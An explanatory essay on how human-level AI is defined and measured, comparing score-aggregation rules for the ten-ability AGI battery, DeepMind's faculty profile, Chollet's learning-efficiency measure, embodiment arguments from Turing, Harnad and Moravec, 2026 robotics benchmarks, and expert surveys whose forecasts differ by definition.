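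The 57% is a 2025 result for GPT-5, which was released in August of that year, and the best systems now would probably score higher. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Hendrycks's group does not seem to have published a total for any newer model. Adam Khoja, who worked on the paper and wrote an article about it with Hiscott, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

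Results from other tests can't simply fill the gap. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed, and notes that Astra has not been tested directly on some of the abilities they cover. It also points out that an achievement belongs to the system that produced it. A list of the best score any model has achieved on each ability would therefore not describe any existing machine. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal model. Astra only helped to formalise and check it, and outside experts had not yet examined the proof when AGI Society wrote.

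The thresholds may also not match the "well-educated adult" in the definition. The researchers chose them rather than deriving them from a sample of adults who took the whole battery. *A Definition of AGI* says that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is much more than a degree requires, since many people with degrees would lose points on calculus alone.

### Adding up ten scores

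The total depends on how someone combines the ten scores. GPT-5's scores, each out of 10, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. The paper uses the ordinary mean:

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 5.7, or 57%

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

A single score of zero makes the product of all the scores zero. The minimum, which counts only the lowest score, is also zero. The same model is therefore rated either more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on how its scores are combined.

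| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one point for memory storage | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 58% | A point gained on one ability fully makes up for a point lost on another |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | Strengths make up for a weakness less and less as it gets closer to zero |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | Strengths never make up for a weakness |

The best rule depends on how many of the abilities each piece of work needs. If every piece of work needed only one ability, and each ability came up equally often, the mean would be a reasonable guide to how much of the work a machine could do. Translating single sentences, for example, doesn't require long-term memory. If every piece of work needed all ten, the minimum would be the better guide, because the weakest ability would limit everything. Most jobs are somewhere in between. A bookkeeper who does sums perfectly but forgets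 every client overnight is still some use, though much less than the mean would imply.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall despite being badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

The stricter rules depend heavily on where someone draws the line between two abilities. Earlier versions of CHC theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Averaging GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 for these into a single 2 leaves nine abilities and no zero. The mean then rises only from 57% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54%, even though GPT-5's memory is no better. A rule that lets one zero cancel every other score also needs finer measurements than these, because a system that just misses an all-or-nothing threshold can get the same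 zero as one with no ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities, sᵢ is the score on ability i, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and no memory storage would get a little under 40%, which seems closer to the truth than 90% or 0.

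Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, and replaced its zero with a millionth of full marks so that the formulas would work. This gives a geometric mean of 16%, but that figure depends on an arbitrary choice, and using a billionth instead would give about 8%. The 24% figure is more stable, since a true zero lowers it only to about 22%, but it depends on the range of p. A range from 0 to 1 would give well over 40%.

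Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentages come from different tests and there is no reason 24% on one should mean the same as 24% on the other.

### DeepMind's profile

DeepMind's framework avoids a total. Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, but their list differs from the one Hendrycks used. Eight of them are basic:

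- perception, or taking in information from the senses
- generation, or producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing what you know and monitoring your own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and reading are no longer separate headings, while attention, metacognition and social cognition now have their own. The researchers don't count processing speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want to measure it.

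A system attempts many tasks aimed at each faculty, and then a large sample of people does the same tasks. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues limit the sample to adults who finished secondary school because they want to include abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with some schooling.

The tasks should be *held out* (unpublished) so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks of different kinds and levels of difficulty. If every reasoning question is multiple choice, a system may do well because it is good at multiple choice.

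The result is a profile such as "better than 95% of people at reasoning, 60% at perception and 20% at learning". A profile is much more useful than a total score for choosing a system for a particular job. A hospital that wants a program to read scans can look at perception and ignore social cognition.

But a forecaster cannot tell from a profile alone when human-level AI has arrived. Setting a date requires a rule such as "above the median on all ten", which is the minimum rule again with a 50% pass mark. The aggregation problem also arises within each faculty, because the researchers have to combine results from many tasks into one score for memory or reasoning. They suggest that a statistical model might do this better than a simple average.

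The framework is also largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects practical work.

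### Testing a model or a whole system

A model in everyday use comes with a *harness*, the software around it that provides memory, tools and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, so outsiders may be unable to separate them, and results for the bare model would be a poor guide to what people actually use. Tests of human reasoning likewise assess the whole brain, although it too has specialised parts.

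This makes intelligence depend partly on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Burnell and colleagues compare this to saying that people become more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. Giving people the same internet access as the machine makes a history test fair, but it then measures searching instead of memory.

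*A Definition of AGI* is stricter about some of these aids. It calls long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and search tools "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that rereads its notes before every conversation may seem to remember its user without having learned anything.

Part of this complaint is about process, which doesn't matter under a performance definition if the notes work. People rely on diaries too. The stronger part is about performance. Rereading everything takes more computation as the notes pile up, and the paper argues that the method breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A test lasting several weeks could check this, whatever kind of memory the system has. For a forecast about work, it is better to test the whole system, as long as the harness is reported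 along with the model and the score.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

An intelligence test for people takes an hour or two and samples a tiny part of what they can do. It is informative because psychologists have tested very large numbers of people and found that scores are related to outcomes such as success at school and at work. They have no comparable evidence for machines. A person who can repeat a long list of numbers backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other tasks, but a computer can reverse a list of a million numbers and be unable to do anything else.

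A machine can also fail a test because of how the questions are presented, which hardly ever happens to people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, the test taker has to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures, and then beat most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged the puzzles in one of the ARC-AGI tests without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, though a person would barely notice the difference.

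Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining difficulty was mainly in seeing the puzzles, not in reasoning about them. That is probably right for Raven's test, although a written description may also make the reasoning easier by pointing out which features matter. Either way, a low score on the picture version would have been interpreted as poor reasoning.

Testing each ability in several formats, as DeepMind recommends, would catch this kind of error. Someone with a strict performance definition might also say that the cause of a failure doesn't matter, because a machine that can't solve a puzzle in pictures can't solve that puzzle. That is fair about the puzzle, but on this view a pass or a fail is evidence only about the tasks in the test, which makes it harder to draw wider conclusions from a short battery. Evaluators would need to test machines on many more tasks than psychologists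 use for people.

### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

A short battery would be more informative if machines' abilities also rose and fell together. Krakauer tested this by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In a 2024 study of 591 models, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the share at about 66%. Both figures are above the usual range for people.

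The 90% comes from a method called principal component analysis, which looks for the one weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If all pairs of tests had the same correlation, r, the share for K tests would be:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated tests, the correlation r is 0 and the share is 20%. A share of 90% corresponds to an r of about 0.88, so on these benchmarks a model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming too.

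Krakauer discusses a less interesting explanation. The models came out over several years, and developers designed each one to improve on those before it, so newer models tend to do better on every test. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age, but having bigger feet doesn't help children learn words. The models also learn from much the same text, and companies try to raise their scores on the best-known benchmarks.

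Comparing models from the same period removes some of this effect. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven models from mid-2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise since the arrival of systems that reason at length before answering.

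The last figure cannot support that conclusion. Four models with random scores on four tests would give a share of roughly 60% on average, because with so few models some combination always fits well by chance. The 92% for the earlier period is well above chance, so the common factor was probably real then, but four models are too few to confirm that it has since weakened, as Krakauer accepts.

Even a strong general factor would not show that AI has reached human level. It means that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but it doesn't measure how any of them compares with a person. Six-year-olds' test scores also show a general factor, though six-year-olds perform well below adults. Krakauer's five benchmarks mainly cover what GPT-5 was already good at, and none of them tests whether a model remembers something a week later. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the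 scores reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skill the models have already acquired, and found little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

### Skill and the ability to learn

The French AI researcher François Chollet thinks most tests measure skill at particular tasks when they should measure how well a system learns new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can make a program skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or programming in the answers. Suppose a company trains a program on millions of tax returns until it completes them as well as an accountant. When the government introduces a new tax, the accountant learns the rules by reading the guidance in an afternoon, but the program may need thousands of new examples.

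Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the test was from its training. In slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

For each task, ω is the weight the assessor gives it and θ is the level of skill the system has to reach. The sum covers each course of training, C, that leads to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. GD is the *generalisation difficulty*, which is 0 if the simplest solution to the training examples also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution hardly helps. P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and E is the relevant experience the system gets during training.

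Suppose two programs reach the same level on one task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and ω, θ and p(C) are all 1. Both start with built-in knowledge (P) of 0.1, but the first needs experience (E) of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7. The first scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and the second scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. An exam would give them the same mark, but Chollet's formula rates the first as four times as intelligent. Because the formula divides by P as well as E, a developer can't get a high score by building in the answers.

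Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, because Chollet defines them in terms of the shortest program that solves a task, and there is no general method for finding that program. The ARC-AGI tests are his practical substitute. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and recognising objects, so that people and machines start from roughly the same knowledge. Each puzzle has a different rule, which makes it harder to prepare for the test by memorising.

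ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". GPT-6 Astra already needs fewer actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games than the typical human tester.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that DeepMind's earlier levels, the battery in Hendrycks's *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's efficiency measure three different quantities, so they are not competing estimates of the same thing. This is correct, although they overlap on learning. The battery includes adapting to unstated rules and storing new memories, and DeepMind's list has learning as a separate faculty. But a system can score 90% on the battery without being able to store new memories, whereas for Chollet intelligence consists of learning.

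Chollet's objection matters less for a forecast about existing jobs. An employer who needs tax returns completed doesn't mind whether the program learned from a hundred examples or a hundred million, provided the company that built it has already paid for the training. The objection matters more for jobs that change, for new jobs, and for the many small things every employee has to learn about a particular workplace. A machine that needed a new training run for each of these might pass a large battery of tests and still be a poor replacement for a person.

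Counting actions also leaves out most of the experience that Chollet wanted to include. Before its first move, a language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize tries to make that experience less useful by testing models on unfamiliar, unpublished games. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and its efficient play would then come partly from that training.

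## Must it see, hear and move?

Nearly all the tests described so far are given through a computer, so they can't show whether a machine could find the right fuse in a dark cellar. People disagree about whether a human-level machine should have to do such things. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three requirements as one: having sensors, reasoning about sights and sounds, and acting on the physical world.

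Sensing, reasoning and moving are separate abilities, and a person or machine can have some without the others. A camera that only records a leak under a sink senses it but does not reason or move. A program that reads a plumber's notes and works out which joint has failed reasons about the leak without any sensor of its own. Someone paralysed from the neck down can look at the leak, diagnose it and tell a friend which way to turn the spanner. An old factory robot could tighten identical nuts by repeating one fixed movement, without seeing anything.

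### The case for leaving the body out

Turing made the imitation game a typed one because he wanted a "fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual abilities. He didn't want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, just as he wouldn't penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration.

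Sight can still matter in a typed game, because an interrogator can ask what a sunset looks like. Turing seems to have noticed this. He guessed that most of the brain's memory holds visual impressions, and he qualified his estimate of the storage a machine would need to play well with the words "at any rate against a blind man".

Turing also doubted that a machine needs a full set of senses to learn. He suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, and accepted that it would have no legs and possibly no eyes. His example was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later earned a university degree. He thought she showed that education requires only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. But he also described the opposite plan of giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English by pointing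 at things and naming them. He didn't know which would work and wanted researchers to try both.

DeepMind's levels cover only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills would make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. They note that most other definitions also leave these skills out, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. The lag is a poor reason to exclude physical skills, since anyone could make human-level AI easier to reach by dropping whatever machines do worst from the definition. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case a body would be a means of reaching AGI but not part of its definition.

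*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skill and touch for a better reason. It aims to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A surgeon who develops arthritis may have to stop operating, but nobody would say she has become less intelligent. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

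### Harnad's Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought a typed test left out too much of what people do. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot. It has to do everything people can do among real objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell the difference. It needn't look human. Harnad thought audiences had already learned from films like *Star Wars* to accept a mind in a metal body.

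Harnad's main argument is about how words get their meaning. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so you can't understand any of them unless you already know what some refer to. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He proposed that some words have to be connected to things through seeing and handling them, and that the rest can then build on those words. He added that many animals perceive and move without language, but that he knew of none that had language and couldn't perceive or move.

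Harnad therefore doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test unless it also had the abilities needed for the robot version. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting sensibly about the world "till doomsday" when everything it knew was hearsay.

Later evidence counts against the prediction. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a text-only model, so it had never seen or touched anything, yet it passed Jones and Bergen's typed test, even when the games lasted 15 minutes. A defender of the prediction could reply that Harnad's test has no time limit, so passing a 15-minute game doesn't show that the model would pass his test. A defender could also say that the model's words were grounded indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text, who had seen and touched things. That may well be true, but a defender who says so concedes that a machine can get surprisingly far with enough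 second-hand information.

Harnad also wanted a test that would withstand Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle can carry out every step of a text program himself because the steps only involve symbols. A robot that sees must also turn light into signals, which is a physical process rather than rule-following. If Searle looks at the scene himself, he does see it. If he only receives symbols from the robot's camera, he is doing part of the robot's work, so his lack of understanding proves nothing about the whole robot. Searle had considered the second case in 1980 and thought it made no difference. This dispute is about whether the robot has a mind, and Harnad admitted that no test could guarantee that it does.

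*Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* places these standards on a scale. T2 is the typed test, T3 is the Total Turing Test, and T4 also requires the machine to match a person's nervous system down to the molecules. Harnad prefers T3. He thinks T2 is too weak, and that T4 is too strict because nobody knows which facts about the brain matter.

As a definition of human-level AI, T3 shares a fault with Turing's game, because a machine must resemble people to pass. A robot that loaded a dishwasher in four seconds would fail because no person is that fast. Without the requirement to be indistinguishable from people, T3 comes close to the AI Impacts definition, if we take that definition to include everything people do with their bodies.

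### The argument from blind and deaf people

Blind people practise law, deaf people design bridges, and Stephen Hawking did much of his work on black holes when he could barely move. These people are plainly intelligent, so intelligence does not require sight, hearing or movement. It therefore seems wrong to require any of the three from a machine.

The argument is sound for any one of these abilities, but it doesn't show that a machine could do without them all. Keller could neither see nor hear, but she still had touch, smell, taste, balance and a body to explore with. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, got the idea of a word across by spelling "water" into one of her hands while a pump poured water over the other. This is the kind of grounding Harnad had in mind. He accepted that a person can lose sight and keep a mind, but thought a mind was unlikely to survive the loss of every sense.

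Colour makes a cleaner test, because people who have been blind from birth can't learn about it through any other sense. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), the psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind people had evidently learned more than a list of facts from other people's words. However, they also knew bananas and cars from touch and use, experience that a text-only model lacks.

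A bigger problem is that the argument is about intelligence, while human-level AI depends on what a machine can do. A blind person can be as intelligent as anyone and still be unable to drive a lorry. Plenty of intelligent people can't read, but nobody concludes that a human-level machine doesn't need to. So the example of blind and deaf people is a good reason to leave sight out of a definition of intelligence, but it has little bearing on a forecast about work.

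### Moravec's paradox and manual work

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that people use them effortlessly and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are not yet very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

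If Moravec was right, a definition limited to mental tasks leaves out most of what makes people hard to copy, and machines could meet it many years before they could clear a table. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or far too hard for both, so the remaining examples make it seem that tasks easy for one are hard for the other.

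Manual work matters to forecasts whether or not the paradox is a law. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A machine that could do all of these jobs and nothing else would fall short of OpenAI's standard, "most economically valuable work", whether measured by jobs or by wages. It would be close by wages, and might pass half if it also did the paperwork of nurses and builders. It would still be far from the "every task" standard of the 2016 surveys.

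OpenAI's Charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues inferred that it probably doesn't, because OpenAI had closed its robotics research division in 2021. That inference is now weaker. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the result astonishingly good after five iterations.

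### Positions in between

Most recent definitions include some perception and stop short of a body.

| Standard | Sight and hearing | Acting on the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Not needed | Not needed |
| Morris and colleagues | Open | Adds generality, not required |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Two of ten abilities, and parts of others | Left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | Part of perception | Motor control is a small part of generation |
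| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Whatever a remote worker has | Only through equipment it controls by computer |
| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Needed | Needed |

Burnell and colleagues include perception among their ten faculties, but think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They describe sight and hearing in detail. They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature as useful for cooking or manufacturing, but do not break them down because it is unclear how much they matter for intelligence. They count text as a separate sense, since a language model takes it in directly without seeing letters. An AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

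Motor control appears under the faculty of generation, next to speaking, writing and using a computer. Generation covers how well a system carries out an action, while choosing the action belongs to reasoning and planning. This separation is useful, but it makes a machine's score for generation depend on how evaluators combine very different skills. A system that writes and speaks very well could beat the median person on generation overall even if it had no motor control.

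In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as having every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This standard is convenient for forecasting because employers already know which jobs people can do remotely. It also makes what the AI can do in the physical world depend partly on what other people have built. For example, the AI could move goods around a warehouse only if the warehouse had suitable robots.

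### Rescoring GPT-5 and GPT-4

The ten-ability score makes it possible to put numbers on this choice. Visual and auditory processing are worth 10 points each. GPT-5 got 4 and 6 of them, and GPT-4 got none. Leaving out both abilities gives:

GPT-5: (57 − 4 − 6) / 80 = 47 / 80 ≈ 59%

GPT-4: (27 − 0 − 0) / 80 = 27 / 80 ≈ 34%

Leaving out seeing and hearing raises GPT-5's score by only two percentage points, because its 10 out of 20 for those senses was not much worse than its average on everything else. GPT-4's score rises by seven. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 25, so AI also appears to have improved less between 2023 and 2025.

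Removing two headings still leaves tasks that involve pictures or sound. *A Definition of AGI* gives 4 of the 10 points for working memory to visual tasks, 2 to auditory tasks and 2 to tasks that combine different senses. One question is whether the fridge is on your left when you face the kitchen window. GPT-5 got 2 of these 8 points and GPT-4 got none. Three of the ten speed tests also depend on more than text. They involve naming the colour of an image, picking out the angriest voice and drawing circles with a mouse. Both models scored zero on all three. Drawing circles also tests motor skill, which the battery is supposed to exclude.

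| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 27 of 100 (27%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |
| Without visual and auditory processing | 27 of 80 (34%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Also without pictures and sound in working memory | 27 of 72 (38%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Also without the three speed tests | 27 of 69 (39%) | 45 of 69 (65%) |

If the test instead added motor skill and touch, worth 10 points each, and GPT-5 scored zero on both, its score would fall to 57 out of 120, or 48%. GPT-5's score can therefore range from 48% to 65%, depending on which sensory and motor abilities the test includes.

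The separate marks also show why sensing and reasoning need different headings. GPT-5 got 2 of 4 points for interpreting images and video and 2 of 3 for producing them. It got none for reasoning about pictures, which includes mentally rotating a shape and choosing the path a zip must follow to close a suitcase. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for judging rhythm or music.

### Seeing compared with children

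Several tests published in early 2026 showed the same weakness by comparing models with children. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions about basic visual skills that don't depend on language. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six skills that children have by the age of six or seven, such as following a moving object and recognising an incomplete shape. The children averaged 95 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 67. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

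The gap was smaller on harder puzzles. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) summarises two tests from 2025 made up of abstract visual puzzles. On MM-IQ, people scored 51% and models 33%. On VisuLogic, people scored about 51% and the leading models stayed below 30%. The models were thus about 18 to 22 points behind on puzzles that people get wrong about half the time, and 28 to 44 points behind on tasks that small children find easy. Moravec would have expected that pattern, though percentages from different tests are only roughly comparable.

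"Human-level vision" also depends heavily on the test. A score of 60% would be above human level on MM-IQ but below a young child's level on BabyVision.

These results come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from 2025 and are about a year behind current technology. Models that can now steer a robot using its camera presumably see better. But steering a robot across a room doesn't prove that a model can trace one line through a tangle of others. Only repeating the same tests on newer models would show how much of the gap remains.

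### Making coffee and building furniture

To pass Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which means seeing the room, working out which cupboard probably holds the mugs, and pouring hot water without spilling it. In a related proposal, a machine gets the parts and instructions for a piece of flat-pack furniture and has to control a robot that assembles it. The machine doesn't have to search for anything, but it does have to interpret drawings and fit the parts precisely. The psychologist Gary Marcus has suggested a harder version of the coffee test, in which the machine has to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

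These tests are appealing because most adults can make coffee and anyone can judge the result. But a failure is hard to interpret. The robot may not have recognised the kettle, may not have known to look for it in the kitchen, or may have had fingers too clumsy to lift it. One way to find out is to let the machine watch through a camera and tell a person what to do, so that the test doesn't depend on its hands. Another is to let a person steer the robot by remote control. If the person can't make coffee with it either, the robot's body is at fault, and we learn little about the AI from the failure.

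Passing a coffee-making test would not prove much about generality, because a company could build a robot that made coffee in every kitchen in the country and could do nothing else.

### Robots in 2026

General language models have recently become good at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

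In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks it completed every time: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Every model was perfect at the walking task. Astra succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks.

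The models did worst at household chores. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Another task covers part of the coffee test and requires the robot to pour at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. The results only partly fit Moravec's paradox. The models found sums on an abacus easy and failed at laundry, as Moravec would have predicted, but walking across a room was also easy.

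Results with real robots are also improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Fable 5.2 on a simpler test with a physical robot arm. The robotics company XDOF runs a harder test, in which models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 attempts per model, the increase is far too large to be luck. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

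Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into an index, in which general language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground calculates that relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The article also reports a less dramatic change that is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

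This progress makes it harder to say simply that a model has a body or lacks one. GPT-6 Astra and its successor have controlled a cheap arm, a two-armed workstation and a simulated humanoid. For such models, it is more useful to ask which robots they can control, how well and how fast.

The highest success rate comes from the narrowest task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

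Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covers, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. It also matters what counts as one attempt. If the 96% is for each bracket and a car needs ten of them, the robot would get a whole set right only two times in three:

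0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

A factory might accept that if a person checked the containers, but probably not otherwise. The robot's job is also easier than the coffee test, because it handles the same kinds of bracket at the same station every day, while the coffee test puts a robot in a kitchen it has never seen.

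## How far does the definition change a forecast?

The choice of definition matters to forecasters if some versions of human-level AI would arrive more than a year or two apart, and AI researchers seem to expect that they would. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that was in effect an experiment on wording.

### Every task or every occupation

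Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. To keep the questionnaire short, they put many questions to only a random share of respondents. On when machines would reach HLMI, which covers every task, 1,714 people answered, while 774 others answered on full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The two definitions otherwise used almost the same wording, and both included an instruction to ignore adoption.

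The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to one group containing more optimists. The later date for full automation is also strange, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The same thing happened in two earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 put full automation 122 years away.

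| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for full automation. This probably explains some of the gap, but people would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

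The questions before the main one also differed. The full automation group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group was not asked these questions. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably be more cautious in forecasting when all jobs will be automated.

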